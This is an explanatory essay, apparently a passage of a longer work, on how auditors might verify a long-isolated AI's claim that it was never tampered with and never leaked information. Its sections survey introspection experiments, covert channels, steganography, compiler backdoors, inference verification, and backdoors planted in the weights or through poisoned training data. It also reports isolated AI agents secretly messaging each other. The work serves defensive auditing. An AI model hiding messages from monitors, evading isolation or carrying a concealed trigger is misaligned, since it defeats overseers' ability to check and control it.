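A defender of the AI can reply that people are no better off. Alston thinks it plausible that memory, introspection, perception and reasoning are all "basic" sources, meaning that any otherwise good argument for the reliability of one of them has to draw on that same source. Nobody has a non-circular proof that human memory works, yet people rely on it. Alston argues that such a circular argument can still justify its conclusion, as long as people can be justified in trusting a source without first establishing its reliability. On that view, an intact AI with a sound memory may well know that it is intact.

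This reply is a good defence of the AI's right to its own beliefs, but it shows only that the AI can know about its past if its memory is sound. The auditors want to know whether its memory is sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later book in which Alston concedes that the same could be said of crystal-ball gazing, and calls the result "a stone instead of bread". He had already accepted in 1986 that a circular argument can't rationally persuade someone who truly doubts the source.

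The auditors also can't use the usual excuse for relying on an unproved faculty, that they can't manage without it. In the same later book, Alston defended trust in perception and memory by arguing that people could abandon such deeply rooted practices only with extreme difficulty, if at all. The auditors can easily stop relying on the AI's memory. To them it is an instrument, like Roxanne's gauge, and they can look for an independent way to check it, as she could with a dipstick.

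Alston traces the circularity of a track-record argument to the situation of the person making it, not to the argument's form. Beings that could learn about trees and goldfinches without using the senses could use a track record to test human eyesight without circularity. The auditors could be in that position with the AI. If they had independent evidence of its state in years 50, 100 and 150, they could compare the self-check's results with that evidence, and the track record would become ordinary inductive evidence.

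Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher whose question Alston takes up, also counted testimony among the basic sources of belief. One could argue from this that the auditors should believe the AI by default, as people believe a stranger who gives them directions, unless they have a specific reason for doubt. They do have one, because technicians have been opening the machine for three centuries. Circular reasoning can't remove that doubt, because it relies on the beliefs in doubt. If the AI knows about the technicians, it also has some reason to doubt its own memory, so a careful AI would report only that it finds no sign of tampering.

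### What Gödel's theorem adds

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, looks as if it settles the matter. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. A system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. Take a system *T* whose axioms a computer could list and which includes a certain amount of arithmetic, and write Con(*T*) for the sentence of *T* that expresses *T*'s consistency. The theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013) summarises, is then:

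if *T* is consistent, *T* does not prove Con(*T*)

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that even if a consistent system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reason for confidence. An inconsistent system can also prove that it is consistent, because it proves every statement in its language.

The comparison with Gödel's theorem holds in one respect. A compromised AI can give the same assurance as an intact one, just as an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. But a system's consistency follows from its axioms and rules, while whether the AI is intact depends partly on past events, such as what a technician did in year 90. No theorem prevents the AI from finding evidence about those events. An intact AI can also truthfully say that it is intact without giving anyone grounds for suspicion, whereas a system of the kind Gödel studied would show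 that it was inconsistent if it proved its own consistency.

Simple tools can be enough to check whether a complicated file has changed. A few lines of code can routinely compare two files of billions of weights without analyzing what the weights do. Gödel's theorem could also mislead auditors into doubting such checks. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of powerful theories within a much weaker one, and the theorem implies that this can't be done. Auditors could wrongly infer that a simple tool can't check a complicated file for changes either.

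### Can a model notice a change inside itself?

Researchers can test how well a model inspects its own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025. He recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer a request to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference was a pattern of numbers representing that concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered. The model succeeded only if it reported the injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept correctly.

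Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers among nine released Claude models, detected an injected thought in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. If an injection has a 10% chance of being present and the model misses 80% of them, a "no" lowers that chance only to about 8%. A "yes" would be far stronger evidence that an injection was present. Some denials still showed signs of the injection. After an injection of "ocean", the model reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

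The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of what he had done.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he had also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and in his examples it made up a reason for choosing it. Someone who can alter both what the sealed AI does and its internal record of what it intended may therefore get it to say it intended the altered behavior.

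Later work disputes what such tests measure. An injection might make a model more inclined to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested for this with unrelated questions and found no such effect in Opus 4.1, but *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found one in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a model may notice only that something about a trial is irregular, and there is no evidence that its reports track interventions on its internal states in particular. An AI's general sense that something is odd could still be useful to an auditor, but it would not distinguish an altered AI from an intact one that had received a strange question.

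A model's activations sometimes contain information about its internal state that the model does not report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default the model denied the injection, although its activations contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) had less success eliciting reports of a "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour, remained readable where the model formed its answer, and could be named without error after training. Yet apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, no method of asking elicited more reports than matched controls did. An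 auditor with white-box access may therefore learn things from a model's activations that the model does not report.

The models in these experiments also face an easier task than the sealed AI, because the injection is temporary and leaves the weights unchanged. Tampering with the weights can also change whatever mechanism might detect the tampering. Lindsey found that base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, did no better than chance at his task. Some variants with different later training often reported injections that had not happened. The ability to notice an injection thus seems to depend on training, so further training could presumably remove it.

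Models can sometimes describe the effects of retraining. Lindsey cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models that had learned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. But to know that it has changed, the AI must also know what it was like before, and its only internal source for that is the memory under suspicion. A sample answer in a grading guide from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) illustrates the problem. In it, the model says that it detects no injection and is just having its usual thoughts about the injected word.

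### What a self-check can catch

The AI's most useful self-check, which needs no introspection, is to calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file of weights, and compare it with the number that the founders stored. With a well-designed checksum, changing even one weight almost certainly changes the result. The check would expose a failing disk, a technician who edited the weights but forgot about the checksum, or one who altered the AI's memory but missed a second copy of it.

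A checksum of the weights would not expose a technician who changed them and also replaced the stored number, or who rewrote the comparison so that it always passed. The self-check would then pass whether or not the AI had been compromised. The checksum also would not reveal drift in the AI's notes, and an AI that reread those notes for signs of drift would judge them by standards that might have drifted too.

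Suppose that half of the auditors' initial 10% suspicion concerns accidents and clumsy edits, and the other half concerns changes that include the checker. Suppose also that the self-check catches 90% of the first kind, none of the second, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of compromise to about 5.8%:

(0.10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.055 / 0.955 ≈ 0.058

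About nine tenths of the remaining chance of compromise comes from changes that also affect the checker. Even if repeated checks eventually caught every accident and clumsy edit, that chance would not fall below about 5.3%.

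## Isolation and hidden channels

Information can leak without changing any of the AI's weights, so comparing the AI with its baseline will not reveal such a leak. To check the claim that there were no hidden channels, the auditors have to find out what could have passed between the building and the outside world. Computer scientists have studied a smaller version of this problem for more than fifty years.

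### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. If the program does its job badly, the customer can point to the wrong answers as evidence, but there will generally be no visible sign of a leak. In the sealed building, the AI is the program, the custodians are the customer, and the owner is anyone outside who hopes to hear from the AI.

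Lampson described three kinds of leak. The program can leave information in storage that an outsider reads later. It can add information to something it is allowed to send, such as the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. Or it can use something nobody intended for communication, such as the load it puts on the machine. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computer systems (1985), uses a simpler division. A storage channel lets one running program write, directly or indirectly, what another can read. In a timing channel, one program affects how quickly the system responds to another.

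A disk that a technician carries out of the sealed building could be a hidden storage channel, and the delay before the AI's answer appears could be a hidden timing channel. The answer itself also counts as a hidden channel because, like Lampson's bill, it may carry unpermitted information over a permitted route.

Lampson's simplest solution was to give the program no memory from one use to the next and forbid it to call other programs. He thought the ban on calls was impractical, because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. If the sealed AI has a document store, it also fails the memory condition, because it could repeat to a visitor in year 240 what a custodian told it in year 40.

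The practical alternative was to list all the channels and block each one, but Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. The founders of the sealed building had a harder task, because their list had to allow for instruments that nobody had invented yet. Vibrations too faint to measure in year 1 might be readable from across the street in year 200, so a channel can open without any change in the building. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so auditors who look only for damage or tampering could miss it.

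### Defining isolation by what outsiders see

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines security in terms of noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

They model a system as a machine that changes state when users give it commands. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let *G* be the group whose activity should stay secret. Write *w* ∖ *G* for the same sequence with all of *G*'s commands deleted, and view(*u*, *w*) for what an outsider *u* sees after *w*. Then *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every possible *w*,

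view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w* ∖ *G*)

In one of their examples, the secret activity is creating, changing and deleting a file that did not exist at the start. If this activity does not interfere with *u*, the system will always report to *u* that the file does not exist, whatever has happened to it. Their definition also covers systems run partly or wholly by hand, so an analyst can include the custodians as users along with the AI.

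Even with this definition, someone still has to think of each channel and list it. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the model includes everything the system shows its users, and they set aside whatever people learn by other means. A meter on the power supply therefore breaks noninterference only if the analyst counted the power supply among the outputs.

The AI is supposed to affect what the auditors see, because it answers their questions. Goguen and Meseguer allow for this by applying the rule only to certain commands. The founders could require that nothing the AI does, apart from answering at the terminal, affects what an outsider sees. But an AI could satisfy that rule and still put secrets in its answers.

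### Why a perfect log is not enough

A complete and authentic log of everything that happened in the building over three centuries would let auditors determine whether anyone had tampered with the system, but perhaps not whether the system had leaked information.

Imagine that the AI holds one secret, whether the founders' seed reserve lies north or south of the river. There is a lamp on the outer wall that passers-by can see. The reserve is in fact to the north, and the log shows that the lamp was always on. Two different machines could have produced that log:

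| | Reserve is north (what happened) | Reserve is south (never happened) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady machine | lamp on | lamp on |
| Copying machine | lamp on | lamp off |

The copying machine reveals the reserve's location to any passer-by who knows how it works, while the steady machine reveals nothing. Their logs are identical because the machines would have behaved differently only if the reserve had been to the south.

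Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why reading the log more closely cannot help. "Does not leak the location" cannot be defined as a set of acceptable runs, which is how Alpern and Schneider define properties. A lamp that is always on leaks nothing, and neither does one that is always off, so the set must include north and south with the lamp on and north and south with the lamp off. Those are all four possible runs, so the copying machine would pass the test despite leaking the location.

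Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs. If *T* is the set of all runs a system could have, the two kinds of property work like this:

- The system has an ordinary property *P* if *T* ⊆ *P*, which means that each run is acceptable by itself.
- The system has a hyperproperty **H** if *T* ∈ **H**, which means that the runs are acceptable taken together.

Every information-flow rule that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty that could not be expressed as a set of acceptable runs. They do not claim to have proved this for all such rules, because the term "information-flow rule" has no agreed definition. Finkbeiner (2025) likewise says in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that information-flow requirements cannot be judged from individual runs.

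Three hundred years of logs can help reveal leaks of secrets that changed during that time. If the custodians had moved the seed reserve every spring, for example, the log would show whether the lamp's behavior changed with each move, and a consistent match would be strong evidence of a leak. This test doesn't work for a secret that stayed the same. If the AI's claim is true, its weights have not changed since the first day, so the log contains no run with different weights for comparison.

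With a working copy of the machine, the auditors could produce the missing run themselves by setting the location to south, starting the copy and watching the lamp. Two runs are enough to prove a violation of some rules about leaks, such as the rule that runs which look the same to an outsider at the start must keep looking the same. But even an observer who can restart a system at will sees only a finite number of unfinished runs, as Clarkson and Schneider point out. Reruns could therefore expose a leak, but they couldn't rule one out for a system as complex as the AI.

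A mathematical proof about the design could rule out a hidden channel, because it covers every run. One method is to treat two copies of a system as a single larger system, give them different secrets, and prove that their public outputs always match. This turns a question about pairs of runs into an ordinary safety property of the larger system. An engineer could probably do this for the lamp's controller in an afternoon, but it is hard to see how anyone would do it for a network with billions of weights. Goguen and Meseguer add that someone must also show that the working code matches the verified design.

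Maintenance makes this harder because replacing a part can open a hidden channel. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule that they must not depend on the secret. A replacement part that always outputs the secret bit never does anything the old one could not have done. It would therefore pass any test that checked its behaviour one run at a time against the old specification, even though it leaks the secret on every run. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* describes it as well known that the usual methods of refining a design step by step tend not to preserve security properties. Custodians who have fitted spare parts for three centuries may have opened a channel even if every part met its specification.

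Even the original system can leak information about the secret bit. If it picks among its three options with equal probability, it outputs the bit's true value two thirds of the time. An observer who began at even odds would then be 67% sure of the secret after one output. To prevent this, each output must have the same probability whatever the secret is, not merely be possible in both cases.

### Hidden messages that no test can find

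The same condition determines whether auditors can find a secret message in the AI's answers. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography, and in 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how well it is hidden. Let P_C(*x*) be the probability that the AI gives answer *x* when it has nothing to hide, and P_S(*x*) the probability that it gives the same answer when it is sending a hidden message. Cachin's measure is the relative entropy between the two:

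D = Σ P_C(*x*) log₂ [P_C(*x*) / P_S(*x*)]

D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they diverge. Any test that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the hidden messages. When D is 0.1, it misses at least 93% of them.

If D is exactly zero, any test raises the alarm equally often whether or not there is a hidden message. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the auditors learn nothing from the result, however much computing power they use. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) defines perfect security as D = 0.

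When D is small but not zero, detection gets easier as the auditors collect more answers. If the answers are independent, their values of D add up. A difference of 0.001 is almost undetectable in a single answer, but after 10,000 answers the total is 10, and Cachin's limit then allows a test that misses only one in a thousand senders. At ten answers a day, that takes less than three years, so a careless sender would struggle to stay hidden for three centuries.

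To run such a test, the auditors need to know how the AI would write if it were not hiding messages. The founders' baseline could provide this, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the auditors could compare the recorded answers with the baseline's probabilities. But the comparison would miss any habit of hiding messages if the baseline already had that habit.

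There are also reasons to doubt that the AI has been hiding messages in its output. A hidden message needs a reader who knows how to extract it, and a sealed AI can't easily make arrangements with someone born two centuries later. A copy of the model outside might still recognise the sealed AI's habits, or some group might have handed down the key. Perfect concealment is also difficult. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* notes that a few earlier schemes achieved it only with a "vanishing rate", meaning that the hidden content per symbol shrank towards nothing as the text got longer. That would discourage most senders, but perhaps less so an AI that has centuries to send its message.

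### The people who read the answers

The custodians could unknowingly act as a channel even if the AI's answers contain no hidden message. They read what the AI writes and remember some of it when they go home. If they adopt a rule the AI recommends for rationing water, everyone in the district can see the result.

Lampson's rule for programs would apply directly to the staff. If a confined program calls another program, that program must also be either trusted or confined. Nobody can keep ten generations of staff confined, so the founders had to trust them. Goguen and Meseguer objected to such arrangements because they thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt trusted parts of a system from its rules. They wanted precise rules for how each part may interact with the rest.

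Their approach seems better suited to the sealed building. An auditor can't check whether custodians who died in year 120 were trustworthy. A rule that no custodian takes a written answer out of the building is at least definite enough for a guard at the door to enforce, although it doesn't stop custodians from memorizing answers.

### What time does to a small leak

The Defense Department's 1985 guideline treated some leakage as unavoidable, because slowing a channel often slows the whole computer for its legitimate users, and suggested how much to tolerate. It classed a channel as "high" if it carried more than 100 bits a second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. Anything below 1 bit a second was acceptable "in most application environments". The guideline also recommended that operators be able to audit the use of channels that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

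Those are limits on the rate, and over three hundred years even a low rate produces a large total:

| Rate of leak | Place in the 1985 guideline | Total after 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a day | far below the level for auditing | 13.7 kilobytes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | auditing recommended above this | 118 megabytes |
| 1 bit a second | acceptable in most settings below this | 1.2 gigabytes |
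| 100 bits a second | "high" above this | 118 gigabytes |

A leak of one bit a day is 8,640 times slower than the rate at which the guideline recommends auditing, but it still adds up to about 2,300 words of plain English.

Noise slows a leak but does not stop it. Suppose a channel sends one signal a second and an observer misreads 45% of them, which is close to guessing. By Claude Shannon's theory of communication, such a channel can reliably carry at most about 0.007 bits per signal, or about 8.5 megabytes over 300 years. Lampson made the same point more generally, that information can get through as long as the effect on an observer is not zero.

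Whether any of these totals matters depends on the secret. A typical cryptographic key is 256 bits long, so a leak of one bit a day would reveal it in less than nine months. A copy of the AI is much bigger. If the model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, the file is 200 gigabytes, and copying it out would take about 50,000 years at 1 bit a second and about 500 years even at 100 bits a second.

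The custodians can protect a key by replacing it. If they do this every hundred days, a leak of one bit a day reveals at most 100 of the key's 256 bits before the key becomes useless, and the remaining 156 are far too many to guess. They can't protect the weights this way, because replacing the weights would change the AI.

A fast leak is more likely to attract attention, though people may still misunderstand it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents the company meant to isolate from one another began leaving each other messages on 12 May 2026. By its account, one team saw some of the messages that month, but the different staff who responded to a resulting outage in July still did not realise what the messages meant. The agents soon set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,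 an inquiry by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. The volume of the agents' activity caused the outage, and a channel carrying one bit a day would not have that effect.

### Limiting how much can pass

Nobody can prove that nothing leaked, so the founders might have done better to limit how much could leak. Lampson suggested this in 1973 as a less demanding alternative to closing every channel, for customers willing to accept some leakage.

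Suppose the founders put a simple device, a gate, between the AI and the terminal. Once a day, at noon, the gate releases one answer from a fixed list of sixteen. Each answer conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, however the AI chooses it. The hour is fixed because the timing of the answer could otherwise carry information too. Lampson called this kind of measure masking, in which the program's user, rather than the program, determines what goes into the channel. Over three hundred years, the AI can send at most about 55 kilobytes through the gate.

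This limit is much easier to check than the absence of leaks. Each entry in an authentic log shows whether that day's answer was on the list and left at noon, so auditors can check what happened without considering other possible runs. They also need to know that the gate would have blocked anything else, which is a claim about all its possible runs. But the gate only compares an answer with sixteen sentences and checks a clock, so engineers could verify its whole design without understanding the AI.

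The limit covers only what goes through the gate, so information could still leak through the meter on the power supply. The founders could limit that channel separately, for example by making the machine draw constant power whatever it is doing. But each such measure costs money or reduces speed, and they can only limit the channels they think of.

The gate also makes the AI much less useful. With only sixteen possible answers, the AI can't explain how to ration water, and it could claim to be uncompromised only if the founders had put that sentence on the list. If the gate allowed a free-text answer of 1,200 characters, at eight bits each, the limit would rise from 4 bits a day to 9,600. The legitimate answer would use most of that capacity, but the auditors couldn't be sure how much.

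With the sixteen-answer gate, the auditors could replace the claim "nothing has leaked out" with "at most 55 kilobytes have left through the terminal". That limit would rule out the AI having sent a copy of its weights by that route, since the transfer would take about a billion years at 4 bits a day. It would not protect a cryptographic key, which could leave in 64 days, or the location of the seed reserve, which could leave by noon on the first day.

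Limits help less with incoming information. A few words may be enough to trigger a backdoor, and any limit that lets people ask the AI ordinary questions would allow a trigger that short. The founders could also have restricted the questions to a fixed list, but then the auditors could not ask who opened the case in year 90.

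## Tampering and sabotage: what examining the system can find

An information leak may leave no mark on the AI, but tampering with its weights changes a file. Auditors can check for such changes very precisely because the weights are digital, so a correct copy matches the original in every bit, even after three hundred years of copying from disk to disk. This check is the auditors' best chance of confirming any part of the AI's claim, as long as the founders prepared for it.

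### A fingerprint of the weights

The founders could have computed a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a stronger kind of checksum. A common size is 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, which would fit on a brass plate.

A cryptographic hash of the weights can reveal deliberate tampering as well as the accidental disk errors that an ordinary checksum catches. If the hash function is sound, an attacker who wants to alter the weights without changing the hash can do no better than try altered files until one matches, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second for three centuries would make only about 10²⁸. Somebody may find a flaw in the function in that time, but while it stays sound, a matching hash is close to proof that the file is the one the founders had.

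The auditors need four more things before they can conclude that nobody has altered the AI they are talking to:

- The weights were sound when the founders computed the hash.
- Nobody has replaced the founders' number.
- The tools that compute the new hash and compare the two numbers work as they should.
- The weights in the file are the ones that produce the AI's answers.

Like any other baseline, the hash can't reveal a backdoor that was introduced during training. It is easier to protect than a copy of the weights, because the founders could have left it with a dozen people outside the building. It covers only the parts of the system that are supposed to stay fixed, which excludes the document store, and it is useless if the custodians have let training continue.

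### Compromised tools

Auditors who compute the hash on the building's computers rely on the building's software. They can read the source code that programmers write, but the computer runs an executable, which a program called a compiler produces from the source code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he had exploited the difference between source code and executable in Unix, the operating system he helped create.

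He first changed the source of the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He compiled the altered source once, installed the new compiler, and removed both changes from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another compromised compiler.

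A technician in the sealed building could have altered the compiler in the same way in year 90, so that the hash program it builds reports the founders' number whenever someone runs it on the weights. The auditors could read the source of the hash program and of the compiler, recompile both, and still get the founders' number. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves. He added that a well-installed bug in a processor's microcode, the lowest level of its instructions, would be almost impossible to detect.

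The auditors can check the hash fairly easily by copying the weights to their own machine and running a hash program they wrote themselves, since such a program is only a page or two long. But a disk contains its own small computer, which a technician could have programmed to supply the founders' weights to anyone copying the whole file and the altered weights to the AI. The auditors also can't rewrite all the software that runs the AI, so they need a way to test the compiler that produced that software.

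Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out such a test in detail. It needs a second compiler from an independent source. Call the suspect executable A, its published source *s*, and the independent compiler T. In the simplest case, the makers produced A by having the compiler compile its own source, and the test goes like this:

1. Use T to compile *s*. The result, B, will differ from A bit by bit, because T translates code in its own way. But B should *behave* as *s* prescribes.
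2. Use B to compile *s* again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A.

If A is sound, A and C both come from compiling *s* with a program that behaves as *s* prescribes, so they should be identical. If A contains Thompson's two rules, C should lack them, because there is no reason to expect T to insert them, and the comparison will fail. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including a Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted and the large GCC compiler, which is widely used in industry.

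A comparison can fail because of innocent bugs as well as attacks. Wheeler's first attempt, on a small C compiler called tcc, failed because the compiler mishandled some conversions of 8-bit numbers and stored certain constants with two spare bytes that it never set, so those bytes held whatever was in memory. He found both bugs only after much effort. Auditors working on software three centuries old should expect many such failures.

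A successful comparison shows only that the source and the executable correspond, so someone still has to read the source. The result also depends on the compiler T. Wheeler allows T to be slow, faulty or even malicious, as long as its flaws don't affect this particular compilation. He recommends a T much older than the suspect compiler, because T's developers could hardly have planted a trigger for a program that did not exist yet. A T newer than the suspect compiler gives less assurance, since its developers could have studied that compiler.

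The auditors should therefore prefer a compiler from before the building was sealed rather than one they bring from home. They would have to prove its age, though, because someone could have tampered with an old copy recently. Wheeler advises using original media, comparing copies kept by different people, and checking them with more than one hash function.

### Are the stored weights the ones that run?

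Even if the file matches the founders' number perfectly, the machine could be answering questions with other weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "inference verification" for confirming that a particular model, running correctly, produced a given text. The obvious method is to put the same question to a trusted copy and check whether it gives the same answer.

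A language model can give different answers to the same input for two reasons. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually chooses it partly at random. Computers also round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different answers, even with the random choice switched off.

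Their solution to the first problem uses the fact that a computer's random numbers come from a starting value, the seed. Anyone with the seed can reproduce them. For each possible next token *i*, the machine computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed, and T is a setting for how much the randomness counts. It then writes the token with the highest z. A verifier who has the weights, the seed and the recorded text can recompute every z and measure how far the recorded token falls short of the highest:

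δ = max(z) − z(recorded token)

δ is zero when the verifier chooses the recorded token. Rounding sometimes makes an honest machine choose a different token, but with a shared seed more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging δ over many tokens separates rounding from real changes. With 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could almost perfectly recognise a model with only 4 bits of precision per weight.

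Cutting the precision affects nearly everything a model writes, but a technician's edit might affect only its answers to one class of questions. The verifier would then see large values of δ only in those answers. If the edit changed one answer in a thousand, a random sample of 300 answers would miss it about 74% of the time. The auditors could avoid this by checking every answer, which comes to about 1.1 million at ten a day. A trusted copy can process a finished text several times faster than it could write one.

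Replaying old answers can reveal tampering that was later undone, which the hash can't do because it describes only the file as it is today. If a technician altered the weights in year 90 and restored them in year 91, the hash would match, but many of the answers from the period in between would not replay correctly. To replay answers, the auditors need a copy of the founders' weights, not just the hash, and a log of every question, every document the AI looked up, and every seed. The log must be authentic, because a forger who had the founders' weights could write one that replayed perfectly.

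Other methods require less computation but still depend on something the auditors would have to trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the operator record intermediate values and that the client recompute selected blocks inside protected hardware. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the client checks random paths through the network but has to know the correct weights. A chip could also sign a statement of what it is running. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) argues that this moves the trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware. A chip maker from the founders' time has probably been gone for centuries.

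A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for much of this trust. It proves mathematically that particular weights produced an answer, and it doesn't reveal the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues report that one system takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, or about nine days for a 300-token answer. According to *FlashProve-Next*, such systems also prove statements about a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, and this version can differ from the one that runs.

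### Without a trusted baseline

Suppose that the founders' number is lost, or that the auditors suspect a backdoor from before the isolation. They then have nothing reliable to compare the weights with, so they have to judge from the weights and the AI's behaviour alone whether it contains a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no practical test can detect one.

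Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company can train the model honestly and deliver a classifier *h*. Or it can deliver a backdoored classifier *h̃* and keep a secret key. With the key, it can take any application *x* and make a slightly different one, *x′*, for which the decision flips:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where +1 means approve and −1 means refuse. The change might be to the last digits of the requested amount.

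The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test is almost exactly as likely to pass *h̃* as to pass *h*. "Efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the tester's access. Passing such a test makes a model no more likely to be clean, so an auditor who put the chance of a backdoor at 10% before the test should still put it at 10% afterward.

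The black-box result applies to every classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a small circuit that treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit sets the output. Otherwise the model works normally. Without the secret key, a tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, and seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help in making new ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as nearly all cryptography does.

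Someone reading the weights might notice the signature circuit, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it. Their white-box result describes a backdoor that even this reader could not detect, but it covers only two kinds of simple network. Both have one hidden layer whose weights the training procedure sets at random and never changes. The attacker follows the procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers, to give them a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would mean solving problems that cryptographers and complexity theorists believe are intractable. One kind of network relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other on the problem of finding a faint planted signal in noisy data.

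Today's language models differ from these models in that they have many layers, and training keeps adjusting all their weights long after the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training, as the signature backdoor can. So nobody has proved that an auditor with full access to a language model's weights must fail, but nobody has a method that must succeed either.

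### Backdoors that come from training data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers the auditors some hope about a common way of planting a backdoor, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data, each labelled according to whether it contains the trigger. The model learns from these examples to recognise triggers it has never seen.

Kaneko observes that this training is a way of learning the trigger rule from examples. A defender with just as many labelled examples could therefore run the same training and learn any rule that the attacker manages to plant this way. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail.

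His experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the argument. In one, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and it was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. Neither the attacker nor the defender succeeded with a harder rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models could recognise most of the triggers they had trained on but did no better than chance on new ones.

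A defender is worse off in the sealed building, partly because the auditors may have no examples of triggers. Kaneko states that access to the weights does not by itself supply representative ones. If an attacker planted a backdoor in year 90 and never used it, the logs contain no triggered answers, and if the attacker did use it, nobody has labelled those answers. An auditor can search the model for likely triggers. When Kaneko tried this with an existing tool, it worked well for rules that required one particular string or two together. More complicated rules required more examples, and with ten strings the tool usually failed within his limit of 10,000 examples.

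Kaneko's result also covers only rules that enter the model through the labels of training examples. A technician with access to the disks can write a backdoor directly into the weights. In work from 2024, Draguns and colleagues did this with cryptographic circuits, using the same type of network as today's language models. Kaneko cites that work but excludes it from his result.

His argument is therefore more useful against an attack before the isolation began, when someone might have poisoned the training data. For tampering since then, the auditors would do better with the founders' hash, which exposes a direct edit even if no one can find the trigger. People in year 300 may also know how to break the cryptography that a technician relied on in year 90, since the technician can't update it.

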